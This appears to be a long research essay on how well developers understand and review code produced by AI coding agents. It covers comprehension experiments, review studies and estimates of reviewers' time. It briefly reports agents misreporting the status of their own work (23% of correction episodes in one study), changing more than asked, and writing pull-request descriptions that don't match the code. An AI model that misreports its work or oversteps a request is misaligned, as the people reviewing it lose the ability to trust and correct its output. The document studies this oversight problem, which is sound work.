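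Estimates of how much time developers spend checking AI output depend on what counts as checking. *Evolving with AI* cites work by Mozannar and colleagues for the claim that developers spend over 50% of their time evaluating and editing AI output. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spend about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Both figures seem to come from the same study. They can both be right because the larger one includes editing, but only the smaller one comes close to measuring comprehension.

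Developers spend some of their checking time on code they don't keep. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 agent sessions in which only 44% of the code written by agents survived into the final commits (the changes developers recorded in the project's history).

Agents also explore code before changing it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a study of engineers at the software company JetBrains, cites a finding that half of agents' turns in production work are exploration or reasoning, not editing. This resembles the old estimate that developers spend half their time on comprehension, but it counts turns, which are steps in the agent's work that can take any length of time. The developer learns from the agent's exploration only by following it or reading a summary.

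Repeating the two main logging studies now would not show how much developers still read, because of the pause rule. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers of production software usually gave agents small tasks that took from a few dozen seconds to a minute. If a developer sat still for that minute, the log would count it as comprehension, even if they were not following the agent's work. Agents sometimes worked on prototypes for 20 minutes or more, and watching for that long without touching the mouse would exceed the five-minute limit and not count at all.

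### What people understand of code they directed

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. Each student had 30 minutes for one feature without AI, then 30 minutes for a similar feature with Copilot. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the application's code, such as which function to examine for a particular bug and how the application would behave if someone removed a block of code.

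| Average per student | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first part of the feature | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Comprehension score, out of 15 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

The difference in comprehension could easily be due to chance, since eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. With only 15 students, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

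All the students worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application a little when they started using Copilot. This should have raised their second score, but it did not. Copilot may have reduced their understanding enough to offset the extra familiarity, although they may also have been tired by then. Students had the same time limit for both features, so the results don't clearly show that they learned less per minute with Copilot, but they did change more of the program without learning more about it.

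When using Copilot, students with higher comprehension scores went from writing code to viewing code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for lower-scoring students. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring students. Checking code may well improve understanding, but students who already understand more will also find it easier to write and check code themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody assigned students to check more or less.

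*Beyond the Prompt*, by three of the same researchers, studies a setting closer to professional work. In March 2026, ten developers with an average of 6.5 years of experience used Copilot as an agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a golf application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes to build a series of forms for setting up a tournament, divided into six tasks with 136 tests in total.

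After each task, the developers explained how they had worked and how their solution worked. Three AI models graded the explanations for the first two tasks, comparing the accounts of the solution with the code that the developer had submitted. The researchers then divided the developers at the median for tests passed and for understanding:

| Developers | Tests passed, out of 136 | Understanding, out of 14 | Time watching the agent | Time viewing code |
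|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with high scores on both | 104.5 | 10.8 | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| One with many tests passed but low understanding | 112 | 0 | 11.7% | Very little |
| One with few tests passed but high understanding | 31 | 10 | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| Four with low scores on both | 43.5 | 8.5 | 11.3% | 7.7% |

*Beyond the Prompt* implies that its ten developers spent an average of about 19% of their time watching the agent and about 4% browsing, searching or reading source code. In the laboratory study by Ko and colleagues, programmers without AI spent about 45% of their task time searching, following links and reading code. The people and tasks were different, and the 4% excludes time spent reviewing the agent's changes, which *Beyond the Prompt* recorded separately, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

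The four developers who did well on both measures hardly opened the source code, so developers can explain a change fairly well without much traditional code reading. They checked the running application more than anyone else and spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent. The developer who scored zero also rarely opened the code, but rarely reviewed the agent's output either, and told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Watching the agent does not fully explain the scores, because the four developers in the last row watched it as little as that developer did and still scored 8.5.

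The understanding score is a fairly lenient measure. Six of the 14 points are for describing one's own process, and neither question covers what else in the application the change might affect. A developer who had an agent fix the late fee for monthly bills could explain the three-line fix perfectly and get full marks without knowing that the program also calculates the fee for corrected bills.

### How closely developers follow agents

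Developers who know a project still look at most of what an agent does. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. The developers followed the agent's work live for 95% of the responses that changed code. They read the diff after 67% of these responses and the agent's written explanation after 31%.

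The developers who split an issue into steps read existing code themselves in 83% of their issues, compared with 60% for those who gave the agent the whole issue at once. They also resolved more of their issues, possibly because they understood the code better or caught the agent's mistakes earlier. The researchers did not analyse how long any of this took, because participants were thinking aloud. They had also asked participants to use the agent for everything, and most participants were new to such tools.

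Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers working on tasks they chose. Nine worked within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others worked on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation. They monitored its decisions and tried out the program, but did not necessarily read the code. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the architecture.

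The pattern is plausible, though it comes from only three people. A developer who knows the field can read a diff quickly and notice what is wrong with it, while one who does not will understand less of it and may prefer to check whether the program works. If this is common, developers read the least when they have the most to learn. The problem is likely to be worse for a reviewer who did not help produce the change or watch the agent work.

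The most recent evidence is a survey of 203 coding-agent users that Wu and colleagues ran in August and September 2026. Of the respondents, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-generated code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. Agents reduced the workload of 83% of respondents. Yet 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, the highest figure for any of the ten supervision activities in the survey.

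These answers are self-reports, and METR's first trial showed that developers' impressions of AI can be far from the measurements. But the two results are compatible, because an agent can save a developer three hours of work and still leave them with 20 minutes of reading that is more tiring than any 20 minutes of the original task.

### Whether agents reduce comprehension work or let people skip it

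This evidence may mean that agents take over the most wasteful part of understanding code. The programmers in the study by Ko and colleagues spent over a third of their session on irrelevant code. If an agent can find the relevant code in a minute and explain it correctly, the developer can skip most of the search and lose very little.

Developers do use agents to help them understand code. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers asked for explanations of the existing code in 27% of their prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents said they used agents to explore unfamiliar codebases or technologies. Among those who mentioned explaining code or errors in Huang and colleagues' survey of 99 developers, ten considered agents suitable for it and one did not.

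This only works if the explanations are right and cover everything that matters. Developers in the same survey disagreed about whether agents help them understand a project's architecture (six for, seven against), and they were mostly negative about using agents to integrate new code with existing or legacy code (three for, 17 against). These answers date from 2025, and current agents are considerably better.

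Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 agent sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent misread the code or the system's behaviour in 12% of these episodes and misreported the status of its own work in 23%. Such episodes became less common over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. The method finds only mistakes that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. Developers who do not understand the code will notice fewer mistakes, so the true number of misreadings is probably higher.

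The other reading is that agents let people skip understanding they will need later. The developer who passed 112 tests with no understanding is the clearest example, though this was only one person. Several students in the Copilot experiment described something similar, including one who said Copilot made them feel "out of the loop". Developers seem to know about this trade-off. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

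Both readings could be correct, each for a different kind of understanding. In the Copilot experiment, the students whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to do better on questions about where to make a change and worse on questions about what would happen if someone removed existing code. Neither correlation remains significant after Qiao and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. Testing it would take a larger experiment that randomises the order of the two conditions and asks developers what else in the program their change affects.

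## What a reviewer has to understand before judging an agent's change

The diff shows what an agent edited, but a reviewer also needs to know what else uses that code and which rules it has to follow. Agents take over much of the searching that comes before an edit, but they leave understanding this to the reviewer. Studies of human review suggest that reviewers do much worse in files they don't know. In a sample of more than 33,000 changes that agents proposed to public projects, people left a recorded review on only about one in six.

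### A caching rule in a payment service

A payment service fetches the shop's record from a database before each payment. This slows checkout, so a developer asks an agent to make it faster. The agent adds a cache that keeps a copy of each record for an hour. The diff is eight lines in one file, and every test passes.

The record contains the shop's fee, but also whether the company has suspended the shop for suspected fraud. Until now, a suspension took effect on the next payment. After the change, a suspended shop can go on taking payments for up to an hour. To catch this, a reviewer may have to learn five things:

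| What the reviewer has to learn | What the diff shows | What else the reviewer has to read |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer asked for | Nothing | The request and any discussion behind it |
| What the changed lines do | Most of it | The definition of the record, to see what it contains |
| What calls the changed lines | Nothing, unless the caller is in the same few lines | Every place that fetches a shop's record |
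| Which unstated rules apply | Nothing | The code that suspends shops, or a message from someone who knows the rule |
| Whether the tests would reveal a fault | Only tests that the agent added or edited | The existing tests, including whether each one starts with an empty cache |

One fix is to add a line that deletes the cached copy whenever someone suspends a shop. That line belongs in a file the agent never touched, so the diff doesn't show where it is missing. Someone who wrote the suspension code would probably see the problem in seconds, but a reviewer who has never read the service has no particular reason to think about suspensions.

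*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems fixed by coding agents, describes such a change in the cal.com project. The agent Devin opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that a project can accept (merge) or reject. The change cached two lookups on the availability page for an hour. No human commented, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity nearly nine days later. Nobody recorded whether hour-old availability would have been a problem.

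### What the agent saves and what it leaves

A developer making the payment change by hand would have to find out where checkout was slow, locate the function that fetches the record, and look up how to use the caching library. A reviewer of the agent's version can skip nearly all of this. That saves a lot of time, judging by how long the programmers observed by Ko and colleagues spent on irrelevant code and how much the developers at the two Chinese firms searched for solutions.

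But a developer also learns things while searching. On the way to the slow function they might have opened the suspension code, realised it was the wrong place, and remembered it ten minutes later. The reviewer starts at the right eight lines and has seen none of the code around them. (This is only a partial advantage for the author. Developers who practise as-needed comprehension often miss distant interactions, so a change written by hand could easily have the same fault.)

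Unlike the author, who starts with a problem and looks for a solution, the reviewer also has to work out what problem the change solves and whether another solution would be better. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) observed ten experienced reviewers thinking aloud as they did 25 reviews from their own queues. The reviewers pictured the change as an extension of the system they already knew, and compared it with the solution they expected and the one they considered ideal.

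The ten reviewers began 23 of the 25 reviews by gathering context. They used the pull request's title and description in 21 reviews and the issue tracker in 11. In a fifth of the reviews, they also had to check other pull requests. Five of the ten said that reviews are more efficient when they have agreed on the approach with the author first. The developer who wrote the agent's instructions has something like this advantage, but a colleague who receives the pull request does not. The colleague can ask the agent why it chose an hour and get an answer, but the agent can't pass on a rule about suspensions that it never came across.

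Reviewers' comments give some idea of how often code outside the diff matters. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, collected 92,042 reviewers' comments on particular lines of agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories. A program found that 6.5% of the comments named an existing function, file or other item that the pull request did not change. In one case, an agent had edited documentation about evaluating data, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent had not touched.

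The program missed about 41% of such references on agents' pull requests, and about 18% of the ones it found were wrong. Correcting for both gives

6.5% × 0.82 ÷ 0.59 = 9%.

Even this count includes only comments that name the item. A reviewer who reads three other files and finds nothing wrong leaves no such comment, so the share of reviews that require reading unchanged code could be many times higher. Farrag found a similar pattern on pull requests by people in the same repositories, and no robust evidence that agents need more of these pointers than people do. So looking beyond the diff is part of reviewing in general. Agents change how many diffs there are, and possibly how well the person responsible for each one knows the code.

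### What reviewers miss in files they don't know

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) is the classic study of what reviewers find difficult. Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft employees, mostly developers and testers, from 16 product teams as they reviewed code. They also categorized 570 review comments and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The difficulty that came up most clearly in the interviews was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Bacchelli and Bird could also trace interviewees' complaints about lack of time to this difficulty.

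In the survey, 91% of the programmers said they take longer to review unfamiliar files. One said that reviewing even a few changed lines in unknown code can require reading "much more code than that being reviewed". 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to reveal subtle defects. These are opinions, and nobody timed the reviews, but the programmers are unlikely to be wrong that familiarity helps.

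More programmers (44%) gave finding defects as their main reason for doing reviews than any other reason. Yet only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) were about defects. Of those, 65 pointed out logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and only six were about high-level issues. Bacchelli and Bird think lack of understanding explains much of this gap, since programmers also rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding.

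Their sampling may exaggerate the gap. They took comments only from discussions with at least two comments, which leaves out every case where a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), a later Microsoft study, found that 88% of discussions with a single comment were useful to the author, against 51% of longer ones. The true share of comments about defects was therefore probably above 14%, though there's no reason to think it was close to half.

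Bosu and colleagues have the best numbers on unfamiliar files. They asked seven developers to rate comments on their own code, and classified another 844 comments themselves. They used these ratings to build an automatic classifier, which relies mainly on whether the author later changed code within a line of the comment. They then applied it to about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five large Microsoft projects.

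When someone reviewed a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project. For people who had reviewed the file before, 65% to 71% were useful. The share rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70% to 80%. Having edited the file made less difference, raising the useful share from 60% to 71% in the Bing project but only from 62% to 63% in Exchange. Bosu and colleagues suggest that this is because many teams have new developers review code before they are allowed to edit it, so people have usually reviewed a file before they first edit it.

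Part of the gap between first-time and returning reviewers comes from the definition of a useful comment. Newcomers ask questions, and the definition excludes questions that help only the reviewer. For someone who has to judge an agent's change, such a question may be the most valuable thing they write. The classifier could also miss a useful comment such as "you need to clear the cache when we suspend a shop", because the author would respond by editing a different file. Such comments come mostly from people who know the system, so missing them probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

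A larger problem is that the study does not measure what reviewers missed. A reviewer who makes one useful remark about a variable name and misses the suspension fault scores 100%. Farrag cites more direct evidence from Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016), who found that modules tended to have more defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. This is a correlation, and difficult modules may both lack experts and have more bugs, but it is consistent with the Microsoft results.

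Reviewers also help keep code readable for the next person. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* classified 2,401 comments on open-source Java projects and found that 42% asked for code that was easier to understand. Developers accepted 84% of these suggestions in a smaller sample. A reviewer who only checks whether an agent's change works would not make such suggestions, and the next reviewer would find the code harder to understand.

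### How long a review takes

Large companies have published several figures on review time, but none measures how long a reviewer spends reading. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found developers at Google spend about 60 minutes actively shepherding a change from submission to final integration. This covers responding to comments and revising the code, so it mostly measures the work of the change's author.

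Cynthia and colleagues also put review at 10 to 15% of developers' time. Bosu and colleagues cite a survey that found about six hours a week, or 15% of a 40-hour week, but that includes time spent preparing one's own code for review. Meyer and colleagues monitored developers' activity and found that review took only 1.3% of their time. The monitoring probably missed reviews that developers did in an editor, by email or at a colleague's desk, while people answering a survey may overestimate. I think either figure could be off by more than a factor of two.

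Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' recordings of 25 reviews last 14 hours and 42 minutes, or about 35 minutes per review. That includes the interviews afterwards, so the reviews themselves must have averaged less, even though the changes ranged from 2 lines to more than 34,000 (most of the largest was an automatically generated file). But the reviewers were experts, nearly all of them working on systems they knew, and only five of the 25 reviews ended in approval. One reviewer moved through the code without stopping and explained that she had been checking every change to the project for a long time. She said a review can take an hour when the change is completely new to her.

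### How people review agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review on 61% of them. AI tools alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

These figures make human review look rarer than it is on projects where people and agents both contribute. Restricting the data to those repositories gives a different picture:

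| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by agents (9,616) | Written by people (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing nearly the same share of the agents' pull requests (30%) as of the others (31%). Duma and colleagues emphasise the large gap in the last row, but it arises mainly because AI reviewers comment on more of the agents' pull requests.

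The difference is clearer in what people wrote. Instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 2% on people's. Excluding those and other automated commands, people wrote about 0.6 comments per reviewed pull request from an agent and 1.1 per reviewed pull request from a person. Some of these were only "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me), so there were fewer substantive comments in both groups.

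Even when a pull request has no recorded review, the developer who instructed the agent may have read all of the changes before opening it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to say whether independent review has increased or declined. If the agent counts as the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common than it was for code written by people. But if the agent counts as a tool, the developer is reviewing their own work, and independent review has fallen sharply.

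We can't infer much from either label about how well the developer who directed the agent understands the change. They know what they asked for, which is the first row of the table about the payment service. Whether they know the other four rows depends on how familiar they are with the code and how closely they followed the agent, and developers vary enormously in both.

Data on speed are even harder to interpret. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that the time from opening to closing a pull request was about ten times shorter for OpenAI's agent Codex than for people, and notes that this raises doubts about how deeply anyone reviewed Codex's changes. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects merged agents' performance fixes after a median of 1.2 hours, and a quarter of them within about six minutes. A reviewer can read eight lines in six minutes but can't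 find every use of a shop's record in a large, unfamiliar service, though the developer may have done that before opening the pull request.

A long wait doesn't imply careful reading either. Rejected fixes waited a median of 24.3 hours for a decision, and 37% of the 480 rejections came within a day and without any human comment. In one of these, GitHub's Copilot agent changed 57 lines of a music app to show stored song lyrics first and load fresh ones in the background. The project rejected the change after 17 hours without comment, so we can't tell whether anyone read it.

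*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, with similar review times. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 54.9% of accepted agent pull requests were merged without further changes. Most pull requests by people were also merged unrevised. Merging without revision could mean that the changes were good or that reviewers missed problems in them.

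Projects often send back Claude Code's pull requests for reasons that don't appear in the diff. Farrag cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which the main reasons for revision were bug fixes, documentation and the project's own standards. Most rejections with a stated reason were related to the project's context.

Nobody seems to have measured well how many defects people miss when they review agents' changes. One could count how often projects later undo merged changes, but projects also do this when they redesign something, so *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) avoids using that count as a main outcome. A better study would trace later bug fixes back to the lines that caused the bugs and compare reviewers who knew the file with those who didn't.

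### What developers do instead of reading everything

Developers are fairly open about not reading everything. In the interviews with 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, held in July and August 2025, participants described four shortcuts they use when an agent has finished:

- They check the agent's plan and assume that the code follows it.
- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
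- They skim the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything that looks odd.
- They trust the agent when the subject is new to them.

Some participants were much stricter. One reads and approves every line of serious work because colleagues rely on him to know exactly how the code behaves. Others let agents run freely on prototypes, which seems fine if nobody will depend on the result. The interviews can't show how common each shortcut is, and 12 of the participants worked for the same company.

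Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory is the most worrying of the four. One participant had recently released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month before. He had just admitted that he couldn't judge Go code when he said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." He didn't know enough Go for his reading to be a check on the code.

When a developer asks an agent to fix one problem, the agent may also change other things, so participants felt they had to review the whole result again. These repeated reviews probably add to the temptation to skim.

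Reviewers took shortcuts before agents wrote code. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues saw experts read only part of a change, concentrate on what they knew best, or form a superficial impression and rely on others for the rest. One said he trusts the automated tests when a pull request is really big. A shallow review of a human author's change may be reasonable because the author and perhaps another reviewer understand it well, but there may be nobody who understands an agent's change that well.

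### Whether tests, smaller changes or explanations are enough

A reasonable objection is that deep reading is an old-fashioned way to get confidence in code. If good tests pass, the change is small and the agent explains it clearly, perhaps the reviewer can approve it without studying the rest of the service.

Tests are the strongest part of this reply. They run in minutes and can check hundreds of existing behaviours that no reviewer would go through by hand. A test that suspends a shop straight after a payment and then tries another payment would catch the caching fault. One of the interviewed developers argued that if people could guarantee that the tests capture everything the designers want, nobody would need to look at the code.

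I think he's right, but the condition is very hard to meet. The service had no cache before the change, so nobody had a reason to test for an outdated record. The existing tests will all pass if each starts with an empty cache. The agent can write new tests, but if it didn't realise that suspensions must take effect at once, its tests won't check for that either. Someone has to know the rule to notice that the test is missing. Good tests spare the reviewer a lot of tracing through code, but the reviewer still has to find out what the service must never do.

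It also helps to ask agents for small changes, because somebody is then more likely to read the whole diff. Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change grew. In the reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed, reviewers mostly read changes of up to about 176 lines from top to bottom, and split larger ones into parts or sorted them by difficulty.

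But a smaller diff doesn't reduce the amount of unchanged code that matters. One of those reviewers remarked that not many things can go wrong in one line of code, which is true of most lines but not of the one that sets the cache to an hour. Splitting work up can also hide faults in how the parts work together. One pull request might add the cache and another might move suspensions into the shop's record, and each could look correct to a reviewer who saw only that one. To check that the change was consistent, the reviewers in two of the observed reviews read all of it in order after reading it in pieces.

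An explanation saves reviewers the most time when it gives the reason for the change. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites research showing that reviewers need this above all and look for it mainly in the description. Agents readily write long descriptions, which many people are reluctant to do. They can also list every place that calls a function, or draw a diagram of how data moves through a pull request, as one of the interviewed developers asks them to do.

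The description can be wrong, however. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) is devoted to agents' pull requests whose descriptions don't match the code. Duma and colleagues cite a finding that projects accept such pull requests less often and take longer to merge them, so reviewers probably notice some of the mismatches. (People do this as well. One of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees complained about authors who say they are doing one thing and do many more.)

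An accurate description can be just as misleading. "Caches shop records for one hour to reduce database load" is true of the eight lines, and a reviewer who checks it against the diff will find that it matches. The fault is in what the agent missed, and an explanation based on the same understanding will miss it too. It is more useful to ask the agent to list everything that reads the shop's record and say what would happen if each reader got an hour-old copy. An agent might well find the suspension problem that way, but the reviewer has to think to ask.

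A second AI can also review the change. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark published in November, tests AI reviewers on 584 cases with known defects, and the best of them catch about a third. Comments from one commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, were useful 78% of the time, yet it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. The share of useful comments, which Bosu and colleagues also relied on, is therefore a poor measure of what a reviewer has missed. The benchmark probably understates what AI review can do now, because two of the set-ups it tested could not run code or use tools. An agent that can search the whole repository has a much better chance of finding the code that suspends shops.

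Like human newcomers to a project, AI reviewers lack some of its unwritten knowledge. Cynthia and colleagues examined 470 discussions in which developers had replied to an AI reviewer's comment but left it unresolved. The most common reasons were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developers had written the code that way on purpose.

Someone also has to read what an AI reviewer writes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches. Reviewers who saw the patches spent 5.5% longer reviewing the change, because they felt responsible for checking the patches as well. The increase disappeared when the team collapsed the patches by default and left the developers who wrote the changes to check them.

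## Estimating a reviewer's hours from the published shares

Nobody has measured how long a person needs to understand an agent's change well enough to judge it. The time can be estimated from the comprehension shares, but the estimate depends on assumptions that often fail. If comprehension takes 58% of the work and the reviewer still has to do all of it, an agent can make the work at most 1.7 times as fast. For a reviewer who has never read the code, the real limit could be below 1, meaning that reviewing the change would take longer than a maintainer would have taken to write it.

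### The ceiling

Let *s* be the share of their time that developers spend understanding existing code when they make a change by hand. If an agent does everything else instantly, and the reviewer has to understand as much as the developer would have, the reviewer spends *s* times the original time, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*s*.

The Pharo study's 70% gives a ceiling of 1.4, and the Chinese firms' 58% gives 1.7. Those firms' developers spent 20% of their working time on comprehension inside the development environment, which gives a ceiling of 5.

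*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work with AI agents in general. The formula comes from Amdahl's law, which says that extra processors cannot speed up the part of a computation that must run in sequence. Here, the agents are the processors, and the part of a task that needs new human thought is the sequential part. The paper describes its simulations as a check that the model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, not as proof of the model. The result 1/*s* also follows from its assumptions, but that doesn't prove the assumptions are correct.

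The ceiling of 5 is too high because it is correct only if the agent takes over everything outside the development environment, including reading the requirements, which a reviewer still has to do. The developers at the Chinese firms spent roughly 37% of their time on their project's own code, behaviour and documents, which gives a more sensible ceiling of 2.7.

All these ceilings also assume that using an agent eliminates the developer's breaks. The 13.4% of time that Xia and colleagues classify as "other" consists largely of pauses between five minutes and an hour. Excluding it from the total raises the 58% to 67% and lowers the ceiling from 1.7 to 1.5.

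The formula applies only if people keep understanding as much as before. At Anthropic they evidently don't, since daily code per engineer has increased 45-fold, which is nine times the highest of these ceilings. Developers can also get around the ceiling by changing what they work on. *The Novelty Bottleneck* points out that they can use agents to take on more routine tasks, which presumably have a lower *s*, instead of doing the same tasks faster.

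### Why the share will rise anyway

If an agent cuts the other work by 90% and comprehension takes as long as before, the total time falls to

0.58 + 0.10 × 0.42 = 0.622

of what it was. Comprehension is now 0.58 ÷ 0.622 = 93% of the total. In an eight-hour task, the developer spends 4.6 hours on comprehension both before and after, while everything else shrinks from 3.4 hours to 20 minutes.

| Original comprehension share | Share after other work falls by 90% | Speed-up |
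|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 1.4 |
| 58% | 93% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 71% | 3.6 |

The share of time developers spend reading code can rise even if nobody reads for longer, because it also rises when other work takes less time. It can even rise while reading time falls, if time on other work falls by a larger percentage. A future logging study that reports a share of 93% would therefore not be enough to show that developers are reading more, though headlines will probably claim that AI has given them far more code to read.

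### An eight-hour task and a 27-hour task

Multiplying the shares by the length of a task gives these estimates of the reviewer's time:

| Time to do the task by hand | Low (20%) | Middle (58%) | High (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 27 hours | 5.4 hours | 15.7 hours | 18.9 hours |

Eight hours is a day's work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the 27-hour figure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report on public models. It is the longest time horizon they found on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of its paper comparing maintainers with contractors.

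METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate an AI's time horizon. The researchers time skilled people on each task, run the AI on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the AI has a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person.

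Suppose that 50% of the agent's attempts succeed, and that the reviewer always recognises a failed attempt, then does the task by hand and can use everything learned during the review. The average time per task is then *s* plus half of the remaining work. For 58%, that is 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.79 of the original time, so the maximum speedup drops from 1.7 to 1.3. For work that takes 27 hours by hand, the reviewer spends 21 hours on average instead of 15.7. The low share gives 16 hours and the high share 23.

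Asking the agent to try again may not help much. On METR's tasks of about two hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 27-hour horizon should succeed more than half the time on an eight-hour task, so the correction for that task is smaller.

METR's tasks also differ from the work the shares describe. The tasks are self-contained, and a program scores the result, so nobody has to understand an agent's solution to find out whether it passed. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and an existing codebase. Someone reviewing a solution to a METR task would probably have less surrounding code to learn than the table implies. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, and that none of its own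 tasks do.

The 27 hours is also the time needed by someone with little or no knowledge of the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. It is unclear how much less time a maintainer would need. In METR's comparison on four short tasks, contractors took roughly one to two hours longer than maintainers, or 5 to 19 times as long. If unfamiliarity adds a fixed hour or two, a maintainer would need about 25 hours, but if it multiplies the time, a maintainer would need between 1.4 and 5.4 hours. A fixed addition seems more plausible for a long task that mostly involves new code, but the comparison is too small and its tasks too short to confirm this.

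Even the times for outsiders are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the newer tasks, the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

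### Whether a reviewer needs the same understanding as an author

An author has to find the right place to make the change, but the agent has already done that for the reviewer. Wilson and colleagues interviewed the student who had reached both 16-hour time limits when working unaided, and learned that the student had struggled to work out where the change belonged. Another student needed only 20 minutes for comprehension because of what the researchers call a lucky insight, which a reviewer with a correct diff has from the start. The calculation therefore overestimates the reviewer's hours where searching takes up much of the author's comprehension time.

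It also leaves out work that only the reviewer has to do. An author knows new code from having written it, while a reviewer has to read it. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues note that review demands more analysis and decision-making than comprehension alone. An agent that writes long code adds to the reading. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), which found that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding, also compared agent users' comprehension with the code they ended up with. Those whose main JavaScript file had fewer lines understood it better, as did those whose file had a smaller proportion of comments. (People who understood the code may simply have kept it shorter, so this doesn't show that deleting comments helps.)

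*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) gives the best idea of how much an author's head start is worth. Its 35 participants looked for mutations, small faults that the researchers had put into the code on purpose:

| Code | Mutations found | Mutations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| Produced by the participant with a language model | 80% | 20% |
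| Never seen before | 66.9% | 33.1% |

The participants also needed less time for their own code than for code they had produced with a model. A developer who directed an agent roughly matches the second row, and a colleague who receives the pull request matches the third. Both would need extra time to catch as much as an author would, and the calculation does not include that time.

The experiment probably exaggerates the gap, though. Participants said they had found 59% of the mutations in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the model's code. In a real review, the fault is usually there from the beginning, so the reviewer has no correct original to remember. The unseen code also contained five mutations instead of four, so the last row is slightly harder to compare.

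Reviewers seem to divide their time differently when AI wrote the change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 people ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. For AI-written pull requests, running the code moved up about one place on average, and checking the context also moved up. A "comprehension index" moved down from 4.1 to 5.0, where 1 is the most time.

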